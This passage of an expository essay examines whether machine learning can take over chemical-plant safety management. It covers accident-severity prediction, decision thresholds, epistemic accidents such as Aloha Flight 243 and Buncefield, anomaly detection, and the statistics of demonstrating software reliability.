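The results for 1 to 10 deaths are less extreme but not much more useful. With a recall of 0.07, the linear model finds 7 of every 100 real releases of this kind and misses 93. With a precision of 0.20, those 7 are a fifth of all its flags, so it raises 35 flags, of which 28 are false. That makes 93 + 28 = 121 errors. A model that never flagged anything would make only 100 errors and so have higher accuracy, even though it would miss the seven deadly releases that the linear model finds.

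No formula determines which measure should count most. For a release that could kill dozens of people, Paltrinieri prioritizes recall and accepts low precision as a form of caution. For frequent, milder events such as chattering alarms, he would give up some recall for better precision.

### Changing the decision threshold

Such models can do better than a recall of 0.07. A year before Paltrinieri's chapter, Tamascelli, Solini, Paltrinieri and colleagues (2022) obtained far better results from the same database in *Learning from major accidents*. They trained on 7,100 events and tested on the other 1,872. At the usual threshold of 0.5, their neural network identified only about 3 in 100 of the releases that killed 1 to 10 people. They then lowered the threshold without retraining the network.

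| Decision threshold | Recall | Precision | Found, per 100 real events | False flags, per 100 real events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.165 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 33 | about 47 |
| 0.011 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 91 | about 223 |

This is a large improvement, though probably smaller than it looks. The researchers seem to have chosen the threshold using the same events they used to report the result, as in the study of operators' responses. High recall is also easy to get if false flags don't matter. Of the 153 ammonia accidents in the test data, 29 killed 1 to 10 people, so a rule that flagged every ammonia accident would have had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.19.

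Lowering the threshold also helps only if a model tends to give deadly releases higher probabilities than other releases. One way to check this is to measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the model's average precision across all thresholds. Random ranking would give an area about equal to the share of deadly releases, which is 0.01 for the class with 10 to 100 deaths. In Paltrinieri's results for this class, the neural network scored 0.01, no better than chance, and the linear model scored 0.06. With a lower threshold, the network would have flagged more releases, but its flags would have been hardly any better targeted.

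The threshold is also a judgement about harm, and a little algebra shows how strong a judgement it can be. Suppose the model gives a release the probability p of being deadly. Let M be the harm from missing a deadly release and F the cost of checking a false flag. Ignoring the release has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

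which is the same as saying that p exceeds F / (F + M). That fraction is the right threshold. At 0.5, M equals F, so a missed deadly release counts as no worse than a wasted check. At 0.011, M is 0.989 / 0.011 ≈ 90 times F.

Anyone who uses the lower threshold therefore treats a miss as about 90 times as bad as a false flag, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate. Tamascelli and colleagues chose 0.011 because it maximised an F-score, a single number that combines precision and recall, in versions that give recall 1.5 or 2 times the weight of precision. They did not choose it by asking whether 90 was the right ratio, and no accident record can show whether 90 is too high or too low. This is the strongest support for Paltrinieri's argument, because the network's predictions of which releases will kill are as uncertain as before, and a person has decided how to act on that uncertainty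 by setting one parameter. He calls such tuning "a form of subjective calibration".

People can also get the parameter wrong. *Meta-learning for Safety Management* defines an F-score whose weight, β, favours recall when above 1 and precision when below 1. The researchers wanted precision for the rig model, and recommended a threshold of 0.6 partly because it gave the highest score for β = 1.5, which they described as precision-oriented. By their own definition, β = 1.5 favours recall. In the same results, the score for β = 0.5, which does favour precision, is highest at a threshold of 0.2. This looks like a slip, but rig staff who adopted the recommended threshold would have no easy way to notice it. It is also a reason not to assume that a setting is sound because an expert chose it.

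### Later attempts to improve the predictions

The 2022 study went beyond the threshold to use five severity classes, the highest for more than 1,000 deaths. It also added a third type of model, which combines the linear model with the neural network. The combined model ranked first, the linear model second and the neural network last. The researchers devised the points system behind this ranking, and they counted success on the deadliest class five times as much as success on accidents without deaths. Different multipliers could have produced a different order.

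Performance generally fell as accidents became rarer. The test data contained only seven accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths. The network and the combined model each identified two, for a recall of about 0.29, and identifying one more or one fewer would have changed recall by 0.14. Only five accidents in the whole database killed more than 1,000 people.

A plant or an industry with few accidents of its own might learn from accidents elsewhere. In *Learning From Major Accidents*, Tamascelli, Paltrinieri and Cozzani (2023) trained two models on MHIDAS and tested them on a lower-quality database that covers only one technology. They conclude that the knowledge carries over and reduces the need for new data. Paltrinieri's chapter also recommends federated learning, which trains one model on several organisations' records without the organisations having to share them. This could help where companies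 will not share accident reports.

These methods make the predictions more useful, but they don't remove the choices that Paltrinieri worries about. Someone using borrowed data, for example, has to decide which other accidents are similar enough to learn from. The National Academies found in 2025 that machine learning in safety-critical systems also needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.

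### How much the three cases prove

The comparison between the linear model and the neural network proves very little. By Paltrinieri's count, the linear model did better on nine results and the network on six. But he acknowledges that he ran the network with the default number of layers and nodes from the tutorials for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. A team that adapted the network to the data might well reverse the result. The underlying studies also date from 2019 and 2020, so their scores don't show what a good team could get from the same records in 2026.

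The rig case has the opposite weakness, because the simulated data may make machine learning look better than it is. A recall of 0.91 shows that the model can recover a pattern researchers built into the data, but not that sensor failures or a lack of simulator training predict damage on a real rig. *Meta-learning for Safety Management* points out that a risk model can be tested only after an accident has happened or failed to happen. For wellhead damage, that test could take longer than the life of the rig.

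The alarm case used real data and gave the best scores. In the first version of that study, the network classified 5,990 of 6,393 test alarms correctly, but the researchers had shuffled the alarms before dividing them into training and test data. During an alarm flood, an alarm at 10:00:03 could be in the training data and its repeat at 10:00:05 in the test data. Each label depends on the following hour, so the two would nearly always have the same label. It would be fairer to train the model on August's alarms and test it on September's. The inputs also included the time each alarm took to clear, which the control room cannot know when the alarm sounds.

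Even three flawless studies could show only that particular models are not good enough, not that a machine will never take over safety management. Paltrinieri's conclusion therefore has to rest on his general argument that every model still contains choices made by people.

Advocates of delegation reasonably reply that every safety device contains human choices. An engineer chose the pressure at which the relief valve on the ammonia vessel opens, and nobody suggests that an operator should approve each opening. They argue that a model could also act alone if engineers chose its threshold with the same care.

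This reply refutes the idea that a person must approve every decision merely because people built the model. It leaves Paltrinieri's claim about responsibility intact, since the engineer who set the relief valve is still answerable for the setting. But the valve's setting is easier to verify than the model's. Its opening pressure follows from the known strength of the vessel, and a technician can test the valve on a bench. A threshold of 0.011 depends on a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false flag, and on future accidents resembling those in the database. The case for keeping a person in the decision is strongest for settings like this threshold, which nobody can check against a physical limit.

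### What support means in practice

Tamascelli and colleagues suggest that a safety manager could use the severity predictions to identify the more dangerous scenarios and direct effort to them. Suppose an analyst has a few hundred possible leaks to study and the software flags some as likely to kill. If the analyst studies the flagged leaks first and the others afterwards, a false flag wastes some time and a miss only delays the work on that leak. But if the budget runs out and the analyst drops the unflagged leaks, the software's flags in effect determine which leaks get no study, even if the analyst signs the report. At a recall of 0.07, 93 of every 100 deadly leaks would go unstudied.

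The same is true of chattering alarms. With a precision of 0.93, about 7 in 100 of the alarms the network flags will not chatter. The operator still sees those seven if the console only marks flagged alarms, but not if it hides them, and one of them could be the first sign of a leak. Members of the same group have also worked on a form of support that keeps every alarm visible. In *Online Classification of Alarm Floods Using a Word2vec Algorithm*, Tamascelli, Mohan Rao and colleagues (2023) sort alarm floods by likely cause while they are still happening, to guide the operator's diagnosis.

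Two accidents from the 2022 study show what a person can add. In both, a pipeline failed mechanically and released crude oil, and between 1 and 10 people died. In one, the oil caught fire, and the combined model classified the accident correctly. In the other, the oil never ignited, and the model predicted that the accident did not belong in the deadly class. This was reasonable given the training data, which contained 112 releases of crude oil without ignition, only two of which had killed anyone, both after sabotage. The researchers suspect that the database entry omits whatever explains the deaths. An investigator who found the case odd could ask how those people died, which the model cannot do because it works only with the fields in the record.

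People who use machine learning to support their decisions need to understand the tools. Paltrinieri expects the human role to become "even more central than before". He wants models whose outputs can be explained, and users who are willing to learn at least the basics of how they work. He considers users' safety culture, meaning their reasons for using the tools at all, a challenge that nobody has fully overcome.

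Someone also has to keep the model up to date. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that machine learning systems tend to fail when something new appears. He wants a way to detect these cases, and then automated and human processes to collect more data, retrain the system and check it again. At the ammonia plant, an engineer might review the alarm model whenever the plant installs a new type of sensor.

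All this is a burden on an industry that is already short of experienced people. Advocates of delegation propose machine learning as a remedy for that shortage, but in Paltrinieri's view, a plant that adopts it still needs its existing expertise, plus some knowledge of statistics.

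## The case against resting safety on prediction

Paltrinieri's doubts concern models that assess known kinds of accident badly. Other safety researchers make the more basic objection that some accidents are of a kind nobody at the plant had thought of, or happen because a belief that engineers had good reason to hold was false. The plant's records contain no earlier example of such an accident, so a model trained on them cannot learn to predict it.

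Quantitative risk analysis has a similar limit, because a scenario missing from the analyst's list adds nothing to the calculated risk, however good the data on the other scenarios are. Likewise, if a model that sorts accidents into classes has only "fire" and "no fire", those two probabilities add up to 1, and the model cannot give a separate probability for an explosion.

### Epistemic accidents

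On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands, lost about 5.5 metres of its roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) uses the accident to argue that some failures are unavoidable even when engineers do their work well.

Engineers knew that the skin of early 737s could crack, but they thought cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. They also expected the metal strips that divided the skin into 10-inch squares to turn any tear aside, so that the skin would flap open at one square and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches, about a metre, because engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade.

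On Flight 243, salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of aluminium and corroded them. Tiny cracks formed at neighbouring rivet holes and suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the strips could not stop.

Boeing had tested for both problems. It pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. It also drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. But the first test used a new, properly bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory, because engineers believed the number of flights was what mattered, and the second used the kind of damage they expected. Running the first test for another 150,000 cycles would have doubled the data but produced no examples of the failure that occurred.

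Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one caused by a technical assumption that proves wrong even though people had sound reasons to hold it. He distinguishes it from what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident", in which small, familiar faults happen to combine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the faults included closed backup valves, a warning light hidden behind a tag and a relief valve that failed. A plant's records may well include every such fault but not the new combination. Before an epistemic accident, the records may be accurate and still mislead, because a false belief guided what engineers tested and measured.

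Epistemic accidents also tend to recur until someone finds the mistake. In 1954, metal fatigue brought down two de Havilland Comet airliners within four months. The first wreck was lost at sea, and investigators could not work out the cause before the second crash. Software can repeat a mistake too, because if a company installs one model at 50 plants, any false assumption in the model will be present at all of them.

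*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) uses the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 as its industrial example. The flood defences performed as designed, but the designers had underestimated the largest possible tsunami, and regulators checked the defences with models that contained the same error. Downer concedes that the example is open to dispute, because seismology had arguably advanced before the accident and the plant's operating company could have responded.

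Flight 243 is also open to dispute as an example, because American investigators criticised the airline's maintenance and the industry already knew about the bonding problem. Downer replies that his argument does not need the example. If some accidents result from false beliefs, and even well-founded beliefs can be false, then epistemic accidents must exist. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are, and Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, result from avoidable organisational errors. His argument is therefore a poor reason to reject a model that predicts pump failures, but a good one against removing a protection because a model or a series of tests indicates no need for it.

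Downer argues that flying is nevertheless so safe because manufacturers kept to similar designs for decades and learned from accidents over tens of millions of flights. A new technology has no such history. Machine learning in industrial plants would also struggle to build one, because plants differ from one another much more than airliners do, and developers replace models far more often than manufacturers replace airliner designs.

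### What the safety reports left out at Toulouse and Buncefield

*Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues, 2013) covers accidents that knowledgeable people could have foreseen. It calls a scenario *atypical* if it departs from what analysts normally expect, so that hazard studies overlook it or exclude it without properly assessing it.

| | Toulouse, France, 2001 | Buncefield, England, 2005 |
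|---|---|---|
| Place | Fertiliser factory's warehouse for substandard ammonium nitrate | Oil depot |
| Worst case in the safety report | A fire in stored ammonium nitrate | A burning pool of petrol |
| What happened | The ammonium nitrate exploded | A cloud of fuel vapour exploded |
| Harm | 30 deaths and €1.5 billion in damage | No deaths and £1 billion in damage |
| Earlier cases elsewhere | Many severe explosions, roughly from the 1920s to the 1950s | One at an oil depot about every five years since the mid-1960s |

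The accident at Buncefield differed from the expected pool fire in how the fuel escaped. In a pool fire, petrol spreads over the ground and burns at its surface. At Buncefield, the depot's staff had overfilled a tank, and petrol poured from the top and broke into droplets. Droplets evaporate much faster than a pool, so a large cloud of vapour could form before anything ignited it.

Suppose a depot logs the level and flow at every tank for 30 years without an explosion. A model trained on the logs might learn to predict overfilling, which would be useful. But it could not learn that overfilling can lead to a vapour explosion, because no filling in the data ended that way, and more records of the same kind would not change this. If the depot combined the model's predictions with a risk analysis whose worst outcome was a pool fire, it would still badly underestimate the possible harm.

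Records from other sites did contain the missing information. Paltrinieri and his co-authors therefore describe Toulouse and Buncefield as "unknown knowns", events that analysts did not realize they could know about. They reserve "unknown unknowns" for events with no precedent on record. The existence of these records weakens both accidents as evidence against prediction. Analysts had drawn on too narrow a record, and a model trained on accidents worldwide might have done better. MHIDAS, the database used for the severity predictions in Paltrinieri's chapter, starts in 1916, so it covers the decades of the ammonium nitrate explosions.

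Advocates of delegation can add that people missed both scenarios. In his doctoral thesis, Paltrinieri applied an advanced hazard identification method to the two sites after the accidents, and the method still did not identify what had happened. Paltrinieri, Dechy and Salzano attribute such failures to low awareness of emerging risks, ignorance of related events, and techniques that do not lead analysts to the right scenarios.

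This is a strong argument against assuming that hazard identification is safe as long as people do it. It does not show that a machine would do better, and these two accidents can no longer settle whether one would. A current language model's training text almost certainly includes descriptions of both, so the model could name a vapour explosion at an oil depot without inferring it. A fairer test would give the model the drawings of a site where an unexpected accident happened after its training data ended.

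### Why larger data sets may repeat the mistake

David Demortain, who studies risk regulation, doubts in his chapter in Le Coze and Antonsen that bigger data sets and faster computers will by themselves produce the predictions that risk assessors have long promised. He traces this promise through the assessment of toxic chemicals. Some models predict a chemical's effects from its molecular structure. Others represent the body as compartments linked by blood flow and calculate the dose at which a chemical does harm. In Tox21, a more recent American programme, a robot helps run hundreds of tests on thousands of substances, and researchers use machine learning to look for patterns in the results. Demortain finds that the older techniques all ran into a shortage of varied and representative data.

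His deeper criticism is that data always reflect somebody's theory of what is worth measuring. Toxicologists have measured doses of particular substances because they thought of risk as a property of the substance. Harm that arises in other ways may leave little trace in their data, however much they collect. Similarly, if managers at an oil depot think of overfilling as a cause of pool fires, they have good reason to measure the level in the tank but less reason to measure vapour at the fence.

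Demortain does not discuss plant accidents, but the shortage of data should be worse for major accidents than for chemicals, because a laboratory can test thousands of chemicals and nobody can stage thousands of depot explosions to see which conditions matter. He still expects artificial intelligence to bring a real advance in modelling if organisations invest just as heavily in data about the whole system.

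The sociologist Stian Antonsen applies Downer's idea to machine learning in his chapter in Laroche, Bieder and Villena-López's *Managing Future Challenges for Safety* (2022). Like Paltrinieri, he argues that every model contains human assumptions, and adds that training can introduce assumptions nobody chose. He describes a 2016 project to distinguish criminals from other people by their photographs. The pictures of criminals came from the police, while the others were ordinary pictures of happy people, so the model had in effect learned to recognise smiles. Testing it on more pictures from the same two sources would have seemed to confirm that it worked, much as Boeing's tests seemed to confirm the strength of the fuselage.

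Antonsen also argues that people can make good guesses in situations they have never met, whereas artificial intelligence works only on narrow tasks. This part of his argument is dated, because his examples are voice assistants such as Siri, and today's general-purpose models can discuss situations that no developer prepared them for. But the point about hidden assumptions does not depend on how capable the model is. The 737's designers were highly capable, and they still relied on a false belief about cracks.

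### Detecting trouble without naming it

The advocates' best answer is that software can detect trouble without identifying which accident it could lead to. An anomaly detection model is trained on data from normal operation, so it needs no examples of accidents. It learns how the plant's readings usually relate to each other and flags departures from that pattern.

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 500 square metres and petrol flows in at 500 cubic metres an hour. The level should rise by one metre an hour, or 10 centimetres in six minutes. Suppose also that the gauge normally strays from the expected level by about 1 centimetre (its standard deviation). If the gauge shows no rise after six minutes, the departure is

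(0 − 10) / 1 = −10,

or ten times the usual error. The software can raise a flag although nobody has told it that petrol vapour explodes.

A check like this might have prevented the Buncefield explosion. Britain's official investigation found that the tank's gauge had stuck, so the displayed level stayed flat while petrol kept flowing in. It also found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months. Staff used to the fault might have ignored the flag, and a model retrained on data from those months might have treated a flat reading as normal. The flag would have been most useful if it had automatically stopped the flow, which is safe whatever the cause. Anomaly detection can therefore deal with an accident nobody imagined if the plant measures the deviation that leads to it and has a simple way to reach a safe state.

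Flagging departures from normal works less well when the departures are small or the right response is unclear. Software that checks 200 sensors every minute makes 288,000 checks a day. If normal errors follow a bell curve and the software flags anything beyond three standard deviations, about 0.27% of the checks will produce false flags. That is roughly 780 a day, more than five times the guideline of six alarms an hour for one console. A limit of five standard deviations would reduce this to about one a week, but the software would then miss smaller departures. Real plant data also seldom fit a bell curve this closely, so the true number could be much higher.

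Some dangers cause no measurable departure from normal operation. No instrument on Flight 243 monitored the cracks, and even modern inspection methods cannot find cracks shorter than about a millimetre. Downer argues that the signs before an epistemic accident look like the minor irregularities of any working technology and stand out only afterwards. If he is right, an anomaly detector will either miss these signs or flag them along with many harmless irregularities.

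### Searching old reports for weak signals

Text mining is a better answer to unknown knowns. Software converts written reports into numbers that represent their wording or meaning, and can then find similar events among thousands of documents. Paltrinieri and colleagues propose a procedure for finding atypical scenarios. Analysts begin with an ordinary hazard study, search for past accidents and research that it may have missed, and judge which of these matter. They then add the new scenarios and define barriers against them. The search is laborious, and software could do much of it because it can cover far more reports than a team can.

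For a depot like Buncefield, such a search should find the earlier vapour explosions. There had been about eight by 2005, or one every five years. But finding them may not be enough. In 2009, four years after Buncefield, similar explosions occurred at fuel sites in Puerto Rico and in Jaipur, India. The danger was widely known by then, so a lack of published information can hardly explain them. Someone at a site still has to accept that an accident like one in another country could happen there, and then pay for protection against it.

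Neither the software nor the procedure can find an event that nobody has recorded. Paltrinieri says this about his procedure and proposes watching for organisational weaknesses that make all kinds of accident more likely.

### Safety through adaptation

When Flight 243, a 737, lost part of its roof in the air, its pilots faced a situation nobody had planned for. They could not talk to air traffic control over the noise of the wind, but they found they could still steer, and landed at a nearby airport. Safety researchers call this capacity to recognise, adapt to and cope with the unexpected *resilience*. In the opening chapter of Laroche and colleagues' book, Corinne Bieder and Jesús Villena-López contrast the safety that companies demonstrate to regulators, largely by complying with rules, with safety in practice, which also depends on adaptation.

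The psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed a related view called Safety-II. The traditional view, which he calls Safety-I, defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, whereas Safety-II defines it as having as many things as possible go right under changing conditions. On this view, researchers should study ordinary successful work as well as accidents. This matters for machine learning because incident databases seldom record the occasions when an operator noticed something odd and corrected it. A company that judges its operators' contribution from such a database could automate their jobs without realizing that they had been preventing accidents.

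Critics of Safety-II include Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who objects that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a caricature because engineers have long designed systems to be safe rather than merely counting failures. It can also be hard to tell a good adaptation from a dangerous habit. At Buncefield, people repeatedly got the stuck gauge working again, and each repair looked like ordinary work going right until the day of the explosion.

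Resilience is also difficult to measure. Paltrinieri and his co-authors offer indicators for a depot like Buncefield, including the staff's average years of experience with the system, the share of operating staff who took a risk course in the past month, and the maximum number of simultaneous operations. Paltrinieri's thesis checks such indicators against the known causes of the Buncefield accident, which is easier than using them to warn of a future one. Experience also gives little protection against a mistaken belief that everyone shares. Aviation engineers, for example, had decades of experience with aluminium before the Flight 243 accident.

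Adaptation also takes time. The pilots had long enough to find an airport, but people beside an exploding warehouse have no chance to adapt. For accidents like that, the case against relying on prediction depends on protections that limit the harm whatever the cause, such as storing less of a dangerous substance or keeping it further from people.

Some of these protections also rely on forecasts. Paltrinieri notes that authorities use the worst cases in Seveso safety reports to set safety distances and plan for emergencies, so a report that omits an explosion can leave homes too close to the site. The strips in the 737's skin were meant to contain a tear from any cause, but engineers had designed them for the largest tear they expected. Reducing the stock depends least on forecasts, because half as much ammonium nitrate holds half as much energy, whether or not anyone has foreseen how it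 might explode.

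## Can rare disasters be predicted from the data that exist?

The operators of every ammonia plant foresee and plan for a large leak, but most plants will never have one. Engineers therefore have few real leaks on which to train or test a model. The consequences of having few test cases are easier to quantify, because researchers worked them out for ordinary safety software in the early 1990s.

### How much testing a safety claim needs

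The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. Each level limits how often a function may fail on demand or, if it works continuously, how often it may fail per hour. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list the failure-free experience that would support each limit with 95% confidence:

| Level | Fails on demand less than | Demands without failure | Fails per hour less than | Hours without failure |
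|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

These figures come from a short calculation. If a shutdown function fails with probability p at each demand, and the demands are independent, the chance that it handles n demands in a row is (1 − p)^n. Engineers want a run so long that an unacceptable function would have only a 5% chance of completing it. For a limit of one failure in 1,000,

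0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.

Because ln 0.05 is about −3, 95% confidence requires about 3/p demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, the number is 4.6/p, or 4,600 demands when p is 0.001. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement at 95% confidence from about 3,000 demands to about 4,700.

For a function that works continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 0.05 when t ≈ 3/λ. At one failure in ten million hours, t is about 30 million hours, or some 3,400 years for a single installation.

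NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the same point about flight software in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would wait on average more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Butler and Finelli also showed that a record of improvement cannot replace the test. In one experiment, programmers removed bugs from a program over six versions, and its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001. If that trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Relying on rapid progress in machine learning instead of testing raises a similar difficulty, because each remaining error is rarer than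 the last and takes longer to find.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined the other arguments that developers use, including redundancy and good engineering practice. It found that, even combined, these arguments fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Requirements have since become stricter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had to fail less than once in ten million demands, and the one proposed for a later reactor design less than once in a billion. Demonstrating the later figure would require three billion demands without failure.

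### When enough testing is possible

None of this rules out measuring software reliability in general. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit. How much reliability engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

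Emergency shutdown systems are quicker to test than systems in constant use, because a plant may need an emergency shutdown only once a year and a computer can simulate thousands of demands overnight. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach a target that would take a million years for a system with ten inputs a second.

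But testers must also know the right answer to each simulated demand. A simple rule gives that answer for the ammonia vessel's shutdown at the very high level. Where a safety function needs machine learning because no such rule exists, somebody has to judge thousands of test cases individually. Faster testing also relies on the simulator being accurate. If there is a one in ten chance that it leaves out something important, there is the same chance that a million runs without a failure provide little evidence about the real plant.

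Ladkin and Littlewood set strict conditions for using the table. Testers must detect every failure, and inputs in future service must follow the same distribution as those in the test. They describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Tests without a jammer would have missed this dependence, however many were run.

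The demands must also be independent. Suppose testers build 3,000 simulated demands from 100 different upsets, each repeated 30 times with trivial changes. If the model responds the same way to every version of an upset, the testers have effectively run only 100 tests, which support a limit of about one failure in 33 rather than one in 1,000. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The ammonia unit's alarm records have the same weakness because most of them come from the month of one outage.

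Conventional safety software often enters service without such tests. Ladkin and Littlewood note that IEC 61508 assigns an integrity level to software but recommends development methods instead of requiring developers to demonstrate the software's reliability. They know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately. Machine learning should not face stricter tests than other software merely because it is new. But according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, most of the established ways of gaining assurance cannot be used for machine learning, so the case for its safety has to rely more on test results.

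The National Academies describe the gap between machine learning and safety requirements as essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. They compare a 5% error rate on a well-known image dataset, which is considered excellent, with failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The numbers support less than this comparison suggests, because mislabeling one image is not the same as a whole system failing. A camera captures the same object many times, and another barrier may act if the camera is wrong. But a developer who relies on repeated images and other barriers has to show that they don't all fail together.

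### Adding what engineers already know

The calculation so far ignores everything engineers knew before the test, but Bayesian methods can include that knowledge. Suppose the designers of a shutdown function aimed for one failure in 100,000 demands, and engineers are 90% sure the function meets that target. To be cautious, the engineers assume that if it doesn't, it fails just over once in 1,000 demands. That rate is barely unacceptable, and a function that fails more often would be easier to tell apart from a good one.

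Their starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the function, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each demand that the function handles multiplies the odds by 0.99999/0.999, or about 1.00099. They therefore need

1.00099^n = 19/9, so n ≈ 755.

This is a quarter of the 3,000 demands in the table. But if they were only 10% sure to begin with, they would need about 5,200 demands to move the odds from 9 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour.

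Zhao and colleagues proved that this cautious assumption gives the lowest confidence compatible with the engineers' stated belief, and applied the method to self-driving vehicles. An earlier study had found that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, the requirement is 69 million miles for assessors who are already 90% sure that the vehicles are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for assessors who are 10% sure.

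The saving depends on having a good reason for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety channels could provide one if they use no machine learning and engineers can verify them by conventional means. In a chemical plant, that would be the separate safety instrumented system. The Bayesian reply is therefore reasonably convincing when a model works behind a conventional shutdown, but much less so when the model replaces it.

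Testing can become futile when there is too little prior evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for the possibility that successes come in clusters. A long run without failures might then mean that the software is good, or that it is slightly worse than required and in the middle of a cluster. A very cautious assessor who has no grounds to rule out the second explanation can lose confidence in the software as the run gets longer.

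An assessor who borrows a pessimistic assumption from one reliability calculation may make another too optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the lowest probability, given partial beliefs, that software will handle its next set of demands. They stress that the most pessimistic starting assumption for this calculation differs from the one for calculating a limit on the failure rate.

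*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) suggests a more practical approach, in which a company starts on a small scale, where the risk is tolerable, and uses safe operation there to justify each expansion. In industrial plants, this might mean running a model at one site before installing it at nine others. Safe operation at the first site justifies the expansion only to the extent that the other sites resemble it.

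### False alarms when the real event is rare

Rarity also affects what a warning is worth. Take a model that examines the ammonia unit once per shift for signs of a serious leak developing. With three shifts a day, it makes about 10,950 checks in ten years. Suppose that a real precursor (an event that could lead to the accident) appears in just one of those shifts. The model detects 99% of precursors and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary shifts. Over the ten years, the expected numbers are

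real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms: 10,949 × 0.001 ≈ 10.9

or about eleven false alarms for each real one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that something is wrong is only about 8%, although both error rates look excellent.

About one false alarm a year is a minor burden if the plant responds by sending an inspector with a gas detector. But if it responds with an emergency shutdown, it goes through eleven unnecessary shutdowns to prevent one possible leak, and shutdowns have dangers of their own. A hundred such models, each designed to detect a different precursor, would raise about two false alarms a week.

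A false-alarm rate means little unless the vendor also gives the interval between checks. If the same model checked every minute with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per check, it would raise about 5,260 false alarms in ten years, or more than one a day.

The 99% detection rate is much harder to establish than the false-alarm rate. Ten years of ordinary shifts give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. But engineers would need to test the model on about 300 real precursors, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100. At one precursor every ten years, the ammonia unit would take about 3,000 years to produce that many.

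### What the records leave out

Even events that occur may go unrecorded. At Buncefield, the official investigation found that supervisors only sometimes logged the sticking gauge as a fault. A model trained on the fault log would have had fewer examples of the fault than the staff had seen.

Under-reporting would matter less if its rate stayed constant. Suppose crews at a depot report one near miss in five, until a new manager persuades them to report three in five. The recorded number triples although the depot is no more dangerous, and a model that treats reports as signs of danger will raise its estimate of the risk. If the company then pays bonuses for low numbers of reports, crews will probably report fewer near misses, and the estimate will fall.

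Accidents that people prevent create a different gap in the data. A pattern of rising pressure might lead to a release half the time if nobody acts. Suppose the pattern appears 200 times, operators prevent a release by venting the vessel in 190 cases, and five of the other ten end in a release. A model trained on these records would estimate the chance of a release at 5/200, or 2.5%. That estimate is right for a plant with alert operators, but without them the chance is 50%, which is 20 times higher. Managers who used the 2.5% figure to justify cutting control-room staff would remove the people who kept it low.

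*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for a monitor that can make a vehicle brake. A safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show that the vehicle needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their simulation.

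The paper is mainly about records that contain too little detail. In its example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. A coarser log might show only four failures, without distinguishing needless stops from missed dangers, a difference that matters a great deal for safety. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their examples concern vehicles, but a maintenance log that records only "gas detector failed" is ambiguous in the same way.

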